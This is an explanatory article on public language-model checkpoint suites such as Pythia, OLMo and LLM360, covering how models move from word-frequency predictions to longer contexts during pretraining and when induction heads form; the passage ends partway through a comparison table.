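# What public language model checkpoints show about how models develop during pretraining

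## What is a checkpoint suite, and what do the public ones contain?

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine these probabilities. The smallest research models have a few million weights and the largest have hundreds of billions. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless.

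Pretraining is the long first part of training. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights so that it predicts each next token better. The loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the average, over a sample of N tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

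The loss is 0 for a model that puts probability 1 on every correct token, and about 10.8 for one that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the training program draws a batch of text, computes the loss on it, works out which way each weight should move to lower that loss, and moves all the weights a little. The learning rate sets how far they move, and most developers change it during the run. They start near zero and raise it over the first few thousand steps (warm-up), since large updates to random weights can derail a run. Then they lower it along half a cosine wave, gently at first, fastest in the middle and gently again towards the end (cosine decay):

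η(t) = η_min + ½ · (η_max − η_min) · (1 + cos(πt/T))

Here t is the number of steps since warm-up, and T is the total number of steps after warm-up. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (*LLM360*, 2023) trained Amber, a model with 7 billion parameters (7B), with 2,000 steps of warm-up and then a cosine decay of the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵.

This procedure sets the initial weights and the order of the training text at random. The computer derives these random choices from a starting number called the seed. The same recipe with a different seed produces a model with different weights and perhaps somewhat different abilities.

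A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints so that a run can restart after a hardware failure. The training system for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and later deleted most of them, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. A checkpoint suite is a public set of models released with checkpoints from throughout training, usually together with the data and the code.

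### What the intermediate copies are good for

Checkpoints show how a model changed during training, which the finished model alone cannot. Liu and colleagues ran four standard tests on all 360 checkpoints of Amber. Scores rose throughout on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a short scene) and ARC (school science questions). The score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, fell and then rose. The score on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, seemed to drift downwards. The final model's TruthfulQA score of 34.0 doesn't reveal this apparent decline on its own.

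Researchers can also use checkpoints to run experiments. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested whether the frequency of gendered words in the training text affects a model's gender bias. They retrained the last 7% or 21% of the run on text in which they had switched most masculine pronouns to feminine ones, and bias on a targeted benchmark fell. Without checkpoints, they would have had to retrain each model from scratch.

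Branching faithfully from a checkpoint requires both the weights and the running averages of recent gradients kept by Adam, the usual training algorithm. Liu and colleagues recommend releasing these averages, but they didn't save them for Amber, so the averages started over each time they resumed that run.

Much of the work on checkpoints looks for points where something changes quickly. A transition is a change in a measured quantity that is fast compared with the training before and after it, and a stage is a stretch of training between two transitions. Both depend on the quantity measured. Amber's MMLU curve, for example, has a turning point where its HellaSwag curve kept rising. Developers also use "stage" for the parts of a recipe planned in advance, which are better called phases. Ai2's *Olmo 3 1125 32B* model card gives the public checkpoints labels such as "stage1-step10000", where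 stage 1 is pretraining and later numbers stand for further training on other data.

### From steps to tokens

A step is a poor unit for comparing models, since developers choose very different batch sizes. The better unit is the token count, the amount of text that a model has trained on so far. Pythia makes the conversion easy, because every model in the suite uses the same batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens:

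1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens per step

143,000 steps × 2,097,152 = 299,892,736,000 tokens

A Pythia run covers about 300 billion tokens, and by step 1,000 the model has trained on 2.1 billion. In MultiBERTs, an older suite with batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens, step 1,000 corresponds to at most 0.13 billion tokens. It corresponds to about 8.4 billion for the 32B Olmo 3 model and 33.6 billion for the largest K2-Horizon model. The same step number can therefore mean a 256-fold difference in the amount of text, so careful studies match checkpoints by token count. For example, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) pairs step 1,000 of the 32B Olmo 3 with step 2,000 of the 7B one, putting both at about 8.4 billion tokens.

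The same number of tokens can still be a lot for one model and little for another. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade model size against the amount of text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published a model named Chinchilla and a scaling law that puts the optimum at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla-optimal budget. All Pythia models train on the same 300B tokens, so the small ones pass their budget almost immediately and the largest only near the end. The figures below are calculated from the models' nominal sizes.

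| Pythia model | Budget at 20 tokens per parameter | Step that reaches it | Tokens per parameter at the end | Final token count ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.28B tokens | about 134 | about 21,400 | about 1,070 |
| 410M | 8.2B tokens | about 3,900 | about 730 | about 37 |
| 12B | 240B tokens | about 114,000 | about 25 | 1.25 |

A model trained on many times its Chinchilla-optimal budget is overtrained. This can be a sensible choice for a small model that will be used heavily, because a small model takes less compute to run. The ratio of training tokens to parameters also depends on which parameters one counts. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out the embedding parameters, which translate between tokens and the model's internal numbers. By that count the nominal 70M model has 18.9 million parameters, and its final ratio rises from about 4,300 tokens per parameter to almost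 16,000.

### The suites and their purposes

**MultiBERTs.** BERT is an earlier kind of language model that learns by filling in masked words instead of predicting the next one. By 2021 thousands of papers had studied it, mostly using a single released set of weights. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *The MultiBERTs* that such work cannot show whether a finding holds for the BERT training recipe in general or only for that one run. They trained 25 BERT-Base models that differ in initial weights and in the order of the data. For five of the runs they also released 28 intermediate checkpoints each, every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and every 100,000 after that. The first comes after as many as 2.6B tokens. They mainly wanted to measure variation between runs, and added the intermediate checkpoints for people who study learning over time.

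**Pythia.** EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia to study how models change with training and size. The original suite has eight sizes, from 70M to 12B parameters. Each size was trained once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: the untrained model at step 0, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps.

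All the models in a copy of the suite train on the same data in the same order. At step 20,000 the 70M and 12B models have processed the same 42B tokens, so any difference between them must come from their size or from settings that vary with size, such as the learning rate (10 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest, 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the largest). For consistency, Biderman and colleagues used one batch size throughout, which for models below 1B is four to eight times what was then standard, and an internal layout that others advised against for models under 6B. They expected these choices to hurt the small models, but these performed about as well as comparable models from Meta's OPT family.

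**PolyPythias.** Pythia has one run per size. To learn how stable pretraining is, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs with new seeds for each of five small sizes, from 14M to 410M, with the full set of 154 checkpoints for every run. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the data order. The training code shuffles whole documents before cutting them into sequences, so even the individual sequences differ between seeds. The paper gives computing cost as the reason for stopping at 410M. The Mistral project's comparable set of ten GPT-2 runs from 2021 has 600 checkpoints per run but only two sizes, and a comparable set of ten Llama-2-7B runs by Madaan and colleagues remains unreleased. There is no public group of checkpointed runs above 410M that differ only in their seed.

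Liu and colleagues started LLM360 in 2023 to make the entire training of modern models public. They regarded Pythia as the closest precedent but out of date, because it was trained on less than a trillion tokens and had no separate phases for language and code. For Amber, they shuffled 1.26 trillion tokens, divided them into 360 equal chunks, and saved a checkpoint after each chunk of 3.5 billion tokens. Anyone can look up which chunk belongs to which checkpoint, so researchers can compare a model's behaviour on text it has already trained on with its behaviour on text it will train on later. CrystalCoder, a 7B model for English and code, has 143 checkpoints over three phases: 345 billion tokens of general text, then 927 billion of text and code, then 110 billion made up mostly of Python and web code. *Crystal* (2024) justifies the releases by arguing that without them, only people with the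 money to pretrain models could do fine-grained research on training.

The same project then trained K2-65B, a 65-billion-parameter model unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan et al., 2025) describes 140 public checkpoints over 1.4T tokens, 120 from the first phase of training and 20 from the second. The team saved 360 checkpoints in the first phase, but each file exceeds 100 gigabytes and they ran short of storage. K2-65B was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, almost exactly the Chinchilla-optimal amount, which is rare among recent open models.

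**OLMo.** The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, builds the OLMo models to be competitive and to let anyone inspect how they develop. The first release included a 1B model, a 7B model, and a second 7B run called 7B-twin-2T. *OLMo* (2024) lists more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, and tools for finding which text the model trained on at each step.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) announces "thousands of intermediate checkpoints" across the 7B, 13B and 32B OLMo 2 models, and Ai2 later added a 1B model. The earliest 7B checkpoint comes after 1 billion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), which follows the model from that checkpoint to the end of its main pretraining at about 4 trillion tokens. *How2Everything* (2026) lists the final pretraining step as 928,646 for the 7B model and 1,907,359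 for the 1B model. The 1B model used half the batch size, so both models trained on roughly the same number of tokens.

Public checkpoints from the beginning of the original 1B run are 10,000 steps (21B tokens) apart. To support research on early training, Ai2 repeated the opening of that run from the same initial weights and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) counts 37 checkpoints in this set, from step 0 to step 36,000, or about 76B tokens. Ai2 warns that the new checkpoints may behave slightly differently from the old ones at the same step, because the hardware and software used for such runs are not fully deterministic.

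*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest generation, which has 7B and 32B models. Pretraining covers up to 5.9T tokens. Two much shorter phases follow, first mid-training on 100B tokens of selected data and then training on 50B or 100B tokens of long documents. Ai2 released all the intermediate checkpoints and the training text, in the mix it used.

**K2-V2 and K2-Horizon.** The Institute of Foundation Models continued LLM360's work with these two suites. *K2-V2* (2025) presents a 70B model meant as a strong open base for reasoning, trained for 1.25 million steps of 9.8 million tokens, about 12T in all. K2-Horizon has six models, from 0.9B to 375B, and MBZUAI's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* card explains that the intermediate checkpoints were published to study how abilities change during training. K2-Horizon is the closest any modern release has come to Pythia's design,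 because four of its models share one recipe and one corpus of 22T tokens, and two pairs among those four trained on identical batches.

The checkpoints are much farther apart, though. The 7B K2-Horizon has 70 public checkpoints, some from mid-training or later. Even if all 70 fell within its 21.9T tokens of pretraining, the average gap would be about 313B tokens, more than an entire Pythia run. Researchers can't use them to study changes in the first few billion tokens unless the developers saved some checkpoints very early.

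**Other open releases.** BLOOM, BigScience's multilingual family, has five sizes up to 176B. Biderman and colleagues report that the BLOOM model with the fewest checkpoints has only eight, and that earlier studies of BLOOM could not follow an effect through training because checkpoints were too infrequent. Ettinger and colleagues class Apertus and Stanford's Marin, like Olmo, as fully open, with data available along the way. According to figures in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, trained on 8T tokens and then on another 3.2T in later phases.

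The table compares the suites. Most token counts for individual checkpoints are calculated from step numbers and batch sizes, and a dash means there is no firm value.

| Suite | Sizes | Seeds | Public checkpoints and spacing | First checkpoint after initialisation | Total pretraining tokens | Data public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base | 25 (5 with intermediate checkpoints) | 28 per run; every 20,000 steps to 200,000, then every 100,000 | 2.6B tokens at most | 262B at most | Source corpora named |
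| Pythia | 70M–12B | 1 | 154 per model; steps 0, 1, 2, 4 … 512, then every 1,000 | 2.1M tokens | 300B | Yes, with order |
| PolyPythias | 14M–410M | 10 | 154 per run, as in Pythia | 2.1M tokens | 300B | Yes, with order for each seed |
| BLOOM | 560M–176B | 1 | 8 for the model with fewest | – | 0.34T | Yes |
| Amber | 7B | 1 | 360; every 3.5B tokens | 3.5B tokens | 1.26T | Yes, with order |
| CrystalCoder | 7B | 1 | 143; every 9.7B tokens on average | – | 1.38T | Yes, with order |
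| K2-65B | 65B | 1 | 140; every 10B tokens on average | – | 1.4T | Yes, with order |
| OLMo 1 | 1B, 7B | 1 | 500+; every 1,000 steps | Step 1,000 | About 2T (7B-twin-2T) | Yes, with order |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 1 | Thousands across the family | 1B tokens (7B); 21B tokens (1B) | About 4T (1B and 7B) | Yes |
| OLMo 2 1B early-training | 1B | 1 (partial rerun) | 37; every 1,000 steps | 2.1B tokens | 76B | Yes |
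| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | 1 | All intermediate checkpoints | 8.4B tokens or earlier | 5.9T (7B); 5.5T (32B) | Yes |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | – | – | – | 8T | – |
| Apertus | 70B | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| K2-V2 | 70B | 1 | – | – | 12.25T | Yes |
| K2-Horizon | 0.9B–375B | 1 | 36 to 70 per model, 380 in all, later phases included | – | 5.0T (0.9B); 21.9T (3.7B to 36B); 15.1T (375B) | Yes |

Pythia's checkpoints start at the first training step, but its models are small and old by current standards. Newer models have trained on far more text but usually have fewer checkpoints from early in training, so researchers tend to combine suites. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which skills appear, called for fairly dense checkpoints and reasonably large models. It uses OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Amber, Crystal and three sizes of Pythia, leaving out Pythia models below 410M because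 they performed poorly. It looks at about 20 checkpoints per model within the first trillion tokens, though Pythia trained on only 300 billion.

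## How do models progress from word frequencies to longer contexts?

In the first few hundred steps of training, a language model's predictions are simple enough to describe with word counts. Researchers usually compare these predictions with those of n-gram models, older language models that predict each word from the n − 1 words before it, using only counts from a body of text. A unigram model (n = 1) ignores context and gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency. A bigram model uses the one preceding word, and a 5-gram model uses the preceding four.

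Suppose a corpus of one million words contains "the" 50,000 times, "New" 1,000 times and "York" 500 times. "York" follows 400 of the 1,000 occurrences of "New", and "the" follows only one. The table gives each model's probability for the word after "New" and the surprisal, −log₂ p, which is the loss on that word in bits.

| Word after "New" | Unigram model | Bigram model |
|---|---|---|
| "York" | 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.0005 (11.0 bits) | 400 / 1,000 = 0.4 (1.3 bits) |
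| "the" | 50,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.05 (4.3 bits) | 1 / 1,000 = 0.001 (10.0 bits) |

A checkpoint that gives "York" a surprisal of about 11 bits here behaves like a unigram model. Data for longer n-grams is sparse because most five-word sequences never occur, even in a huge corpus. When a sequence is missing, researchers "back off" to the count for a shorter one.

There are several ways to compare a checkpoint with an n-gram model. The simplest is to compute both models' surprisals for many thousands of words of unseen text and correlate the two lists. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead compares the entire predicted distributions. With P as the n-gram model's distribution and Q as the checkpoint's, it is

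KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log₂ [P(w) / Q(w)]

summed over every word w in the vocabulary and averaged over many contexts. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Correlation is blind to some differences that KL divergence picks up. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, point out that two unigram models would correlate almost perfectly even if one concentrated its probability on common words much more sharply than the other.

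### The original runs

Karpathy and colleagues reported in 2016 that recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, go through a stage of making n-gram-like predictions. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) extended this finding to transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. Chang and Bergen trained two recurrent networks (LSTMs) with 37M and 51M parameters, a 108M model built like GPT-2 and a 109M model built like BERT. They trained each model for five passes over a corpus of roughly 850 million tokens and measured the KL divergence at about 200 checkpoints.

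All four models first approached the unigram distribution and then moved away from it. The approach is clearest for rare words. "Lollipop" is so rare that its unigram surprisal is higher than the surprisal from random guessing. The LSTM's surprisal for "lollipop" rose towards the unigram value, which means the model got worse at predicting the word, because it was learning how often words occur.

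Evidence for a bigram period needs more care because unigram and bigram distributions overlap, so any model that approaches one also gets closer to the other. Chang and Bergen therefore examined the models' predictions after they began to move away from the unigram distribution. The predictions kept approaching the bigram distribution for a while, then moved away from it too.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained five 124M-parameter GPT-2-style models with different seeds and correlated the models' surprisals with those of n-gram models on a million tokens of unseen text. The models were most similar to a unigram model at around step 1,000 (33 million tokens). Their similarity to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models then peaked in that order.

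Text generated from these checkpoints shows the same progress. After 100 steps (3.3 million training tokens), 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000 (330 million training tokens), they mostly wrote coherent sentences, with some repetition.

Predictions for individual words can get worse during pretraining. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 cases where a model seemed to learn a word very early even though the word was very unlikely given the four words before it. In 89% of these cases, surprisal was lowest within the first 1,000 steps and then rose substantially. But in 96% of the cases, surprisal never fell more than 5% below the level of random guessing, so the models seemed to learn these words early only because they never learned them well. An early drop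 in surprisal therefore doesn't always mean that a model has learned to predict a word in its context.

### Tests on the public suites

Both studies used the researchers' own models, none larger than 124M parameters. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on Pythia models with 14M to 12B parameters. They built unigram and bigram models from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, and used them to generate nonsense text that matches the corpus's frequencies of words or word pairs but has no other structure. They then measured each Pythia checkpoint's loss on this text. A model that relies only on word pairs should do better on the bigram text than one that expects longer-range structure, because the text has none.

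The loss on unigram and bigram text fell steeply, reached a trough between steps 64 and 256 (134 to 537 million tokens), and rose until about step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens). The trough came earlier for unigram text than for bigram text. Belrose and colleagues had found the same U-shaped curve in image classifiers, but in the language models the loss then fell again. On 3-gram text, the loss levelled off while the other two losses rose.

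Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, meaning that the model adapts its predictions to the text it has been given so far. Thousands of tokens of bigram text are enough for a model to detect the bigram pattern. To check this explanation, they measured whether the loss of Pythia-12B falls from the beginning to the end of each sequence, and found that it did at later checkpoints but not at the earliest ones. The timing fits loosely. Some of this effect had appeared on unigram text by step 1,000, but it appeared on bigram text only after step 8,000 (17 billion tokens), well after the overall loss had begun to fall again. They call the evidence correlational.

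Fehlauer and colleagues used KL divergence to study the start of this process in the PolyPythias models. Until about step 16 (34 million tokens), the models give every token nearly equal probability. Between steps 16 and 256, their outputs shift to the unigram distribution, and models with different seeds become much more alike. After step 256, the outputs start to move away from that distribution. The outputs may change little before step 16 simply because the learning rate is still tiny. The MultiBERTs checkpoints start too late to show any of this.

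*The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) gives indirect evidence of the unigram period. Word frequency is a better predictor than language model surprisal of how novel people find a metaphor. Across the 154 checkpoints of Pythia-70M, the correlation between surprisal and word frequency peaks at 0.62 after 128 steps (268 million tokens) and later settles at 0.45.

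The broadest test comes from Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They used 1,418 checkpoints in all:

- Pythia from 14M to 12B, with the extra PolyPythias seeds for the small sizes.
- The Mistral project's GPT-2 models with 117M and 345M parameters, trained on a different corpus, OpenWebText.
- 18 new models, also trained on OpenWebText: six seeds each of a 160M Pythia-style transformer, a 130M Mamba and a 169M RWKV. Mamba and RWKV are recent alternatives to the transformer.

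Researchers computed each model's probability for tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences, and correlated the log probabilities with those from n-gram models built from that model's own training corpus. In every model, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, followed by each longer n-gram in turn, up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell furthest in the largest models.

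They also fitted a regression that predicts a model's log-probability for a word from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. At the height of the unigram period, these three variables explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model, mostly because of frequency. The share then dropped but never fell below half, even in Pythia-12B at the end of training. Frequent words also kept a higher probability than their 5-gram counts justify, so the unigram period has a lasting effect.

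### When the peaks come

The order is the same in all these models, but the timing varies a good deal. Chang and colleagues put the unigram peak at 33 million tokens, when Pythia's outputs are still nearly uniform. Michaelov and colleagues found that the models trained on OpenWebText generally went through the phases in fewer steps than Pythia did, even though each of their steps covered only about a quarter as many tokens. The peaks therefore don't occur at the same token count in every model. Larger Pythia models reached them earlier than smaller ones, but the smaller of the two Mistral GPT-2 models reached them before the larger.

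The timing also depends on the measure. In Pythia, loss on bigram text reaches its minimum by step 256, or about 0.5 billion tokens. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) finds that the correlation with bigram and trigram probabilities peaks around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. The two results are probably compatible, because when a model starts to use longer contexts, its loss on bigram text rises immediately, but its surprisals on real text can still rank words much as a bigram model would. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000, so the peak could lie well to either side of step 1,000.

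Michaelov and Levy use these peaks to explain an odd result from Oh and Schuler, who found that Pythia models get better at predicting how long people look at each word until about step 1,000 of training and then get worse, even as they become better language models. Michaelov and Levy compared the Pythia models with eye-tracking data from 470 people who read 55 short passages. In almost every case, a model's surprisals fitted the reading times best at the point in training where they were most like n-gram surprisals. Michaelov and Levy propose that readers' eyes move on before the brain has fully worked out the context, so reading speed depends mainly on the last word or two.

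### What remains inside the network

These comparisons concern only outputs. As Chang and colleagues note, a model can assign a word the same surprisal at two points in training by quite different internal means. In 2025 Chang and Bergen looked for the n-gram computation itself and identified bigram subnetworks in Pythia, small parts of the network that predict the next token from the current one alone. According to Michaelov and colleagues' summary, these circuits persist throughout training but appear to become less effective and less distinct in its later stages. This agrees with the lasting influence of word frequency in their own regression, and suggests that models build later abilities on the early statistics and keep at least part of the early computation. Whether Mamba and RWKV models also keep such circuits is an open question.

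### Why this order?

Part of the answer follows from the loss. Suppose that a model cannot use context yet and outputs the same distribution q everywhere. Its expected loss is then

L(q) = −Σ p(w) · log q(w)

where p(w) is the frequency of word w. This is smallest when q equals p, so the best a model can do without context is to reproduce the word frequencies. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, gives the intuition: if you know nothing about a language, you should bet on "the" and against "zoologist". Each additional word of context lowers the best achievable loss. On the Pile, a perfect unigram model would reach 2.89 bits per byte of unigram text and a perfect bigram model 2.04 on bigram text, by Belrose and colleagues' calculation.

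That explains why models move past the unigram stage, but not why they add context one word at a time. The likely reason is that shorter patterns have more examples in the training data. A single batch contains thousands of examples of "the". Most pairs of words are far rarer than the words in them, and most five-word sequences are rarer still. Chang and colleagues found that a token's frequency alone accounted for 76% of the variation in when their models learned to predict it. Adding the token's 5-gram probability raised this by only 0.1 percentage points.

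The idea that neural networks pick up simple patterns in their data first is called simplicity bias. Belrose and colleagues work with a precise version, the distributional simplicity bias, which is about moments. The first moment of a dataset is the mean, the second describes how pairs of variables vary together, and higher moments describe larger groups. They expand the expected loss around the mean input μ:

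E[L(x)] = Σ_α [(∂^α L)(μ) / α!] · E[(x − μ)^α]

Each term multiplies one moment of the data by a derivative of the loss and divides by α!, which grows quickly with the order of the moment. If the derivatives are well behaved, the higher-order terms should be tiny at the start of training. The model should therefore learn from the low-order terms first.

Belrose and colleagues apply this to text by representing each token as a vector with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Averaging these vectors gives the word frequencies, and averaging the products of entries at neighbouring positions gives the frequencies of word pairs. They prove that every moment of text encoded in this way is an n-gram statistic and vice versa, so learning unigrams before longer n-grams is the same bias in text. The expansion motivates this order but does not prove it, because it relies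 on an assumption about the derivatives and gives little information about what happens after training changes them.

A more recent theory, from *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), tries to predict the learning curves themselves. It treats the loss at each context length n as a separate curve that falls towards its own floor and has its own characteristic amount of data. After rescaling, the curves for different n should roughly coincide. The theory assumes that a network learns quickly within the context length it can already use, which should be true of a class of deep networks that includes language models, but not of shallow networks, kernel methods or n-gram models. In this account, the statistics of language set the floors, but the architecture still affects how fast the loss falls towards them.

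The alternative explanation is that the architecture favours nearby words. This is plausible for LSTMs, which process tokens one at a time. Chang and Bergen argue that it doesn't explain their transformers, which went through a bigram period even though their position embeddings started out random and so gave them no built-in preference for adjacent positions. Michaelov and colleagues made a tighter comparison by training transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on the same sequences at the same steps. From step 80 (about 42 million tokens), the three architectures' predictions correlated at 0.93 or more. Mamba and RWKV went through the same stages in the same order, though the evidence comes only from models of 130M to 169M parameters trained on about 2 billion tokens.

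Michaelov and colleagues conclude that predicting the next word may be the largest factor, and perhaps the decisive one. The cause may be more general, though, because Chang and Bergen also found unigram and bigram periods in BERT, which doesn't predict the next word. The image classifiers in Belrose and colleagues' experiments also learned means and pairwise relationships before anything more complex, including one trained with a different optimiser and no warm-up. Simplicity bias in gradient descent would account for the next-word predictors, BERT and the image classifiers. In *Position*, a paper arguing for a science of training dynamics, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that researchers studying simplicity bias are still assembling the mechanistic pieces that an explanation would need.

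Comparing architectures can only rule out causes that the architectures don't share. A more direct test would change the text and keep the same network. One could build a corpus in which the previous word doesn't help predict the next one, but the word five places back helps as much as the previous word normally does. If the statistics of the text alone determine the order in which models learn short and long contexts, a model should learn this distant dependency about as early as it normally learns bigrams. A long delay would mean that the network or its optimiser makes nearby words easier to use.

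## When do induction heads and other attention circuits form?

An n-gram model predicts the next token using fixed counts from its training corpus. A transformer can also use patterns in the current text. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the next "Mrs" will probably be followed by "Dursley", even if that name is rare in the corpus. Attention heads carry this kind of information from one token to another.

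Each layer of a transformer contains several heads. Pythia-14M has 24 in all and Pythia-410M has 384. For every token, a head computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. It then compares the query of the current token i with the keys of all tokens up to and including i:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the vectors. The attention weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each i, and the head outputs the average of the values, weighted by α. A large αᵢⱼ means that most of the information the head passes to token i comes from token j.

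An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. This takes two heads in different layers. Suppose that a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" once, that the model has just reached another "Mrs", and that each word is a single token:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now holds the information that "Mrs" came just before.
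2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Mrs" matches the key at "Dursley", because that position carries the mark of a preceding "Mrs". Most of the attention goes there.
3. The head copies "Dursley" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occur in the training corpus. A characteristic mistake is to predict "Dursley" after "Mrs" when the story is about to introduce Mrs Potter.

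### The abrupt change of 2022

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Working at the AI company Anthropic, they measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late in a text than near its start:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

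The score is negative for a model that benefits from context, but papers usually report its size without the sign. A gap of 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

The prefix-matching score picks out the heads themselves. Researchers show the model a sequence of n random tokens twice in a row. An induction head at token i in the second copy should attend to the token that followed its first occurrence, which is at position i − n + 1:

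prefix-matching score = average of α(i, i − n + 1) over the second copy

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) uses n = 50. The tokens are random, so memorised word pairs can't help.

Olsson and colleagues tracked both scores while training their own transformers. The gap stayed below 0.15 nats up to about 2.5 billion tokens, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump there, the only place where it wasn't convex. One-layer models, which can't build the two-step circuit, showed none of these changes.

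Predictions of individual tokens changed as one would expect. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared several times, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

All this is coincidence in time. To get at cause, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of two. Each head's key became a trainable mixture of the key for the current token and the key for the token before it:

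kⱼ ← σ(a) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(a)) · kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of a, which σ maps to the range from 0 to 1. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without it. Knocking out heads one at a time in trained models showed that nearly all in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads.

The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is thinner for large models. Olsson and colleagues didn't knock out heads in their full-scale models and had only about 15 snapshots of each, so two changes could easily seem simultaneous. They also note that the models may learn to combine layers in general during this window, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. And a constant in-context learning score after 5 billion tokens doesn't imply a constant mechanism.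 Loss at the 50th token keeps falling, so reducing it by the same amount later in the text probably takes something extra.

### Does the timing hold in the public suites?

Anthropic's models were private, but Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on the public Pythia models in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a network that still reach at least 80% of the full model's performance on a task when the activations elsewhere come from a misleading input. They extracted circuits for four simple tasks from models of 70M to 2.8B parameters, and measured only performance in the 6.9B and 12B models.

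In most of these models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Immediately afterwards, the models learned the "greater-than" task, which is to predict a plausible end date for a war that began in, say, 1732. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series such as numbers or weekdays, appeared at about the same time. Name-mover heads, which copy a person's name to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

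Larger models learned these abilities sooner only up to a point. On the task that uses name-mover heads, models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the learning curves of the 6.9B and 12B models were more like the 160M model's.

The Pythia models share one training recipe, and Tigges and colleagues say they can't rule out that their results are specific to Pythia. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares Pythia-1B with a July 2024 version of OLMo 1B and with OLMoE, an Ai2 model that activates only some of its weights for each token. Xu counts a head as an induction head if its attention to the induction target is more than 50 times its attention elsewhere.

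Xu reports that induction appears in Pythia-1B at about 6 billion tokens, but the main comparison has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000. A separate calibration in the paper includes step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, where the strongest head already has a ratio of 125. This agrees with Tigges and colleagues. For OLMo, Xu reports in the text that the first induction head appears at about 10 billion tokens, but a table in the paper shows one of the three final heads passing the test at 2 billion.

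| Models | Source | Tokens when induction heads appear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own models | Olsson and colleagues | 2.5B to 5B |
| Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | Tigges and colleagues | Soon after 2B |
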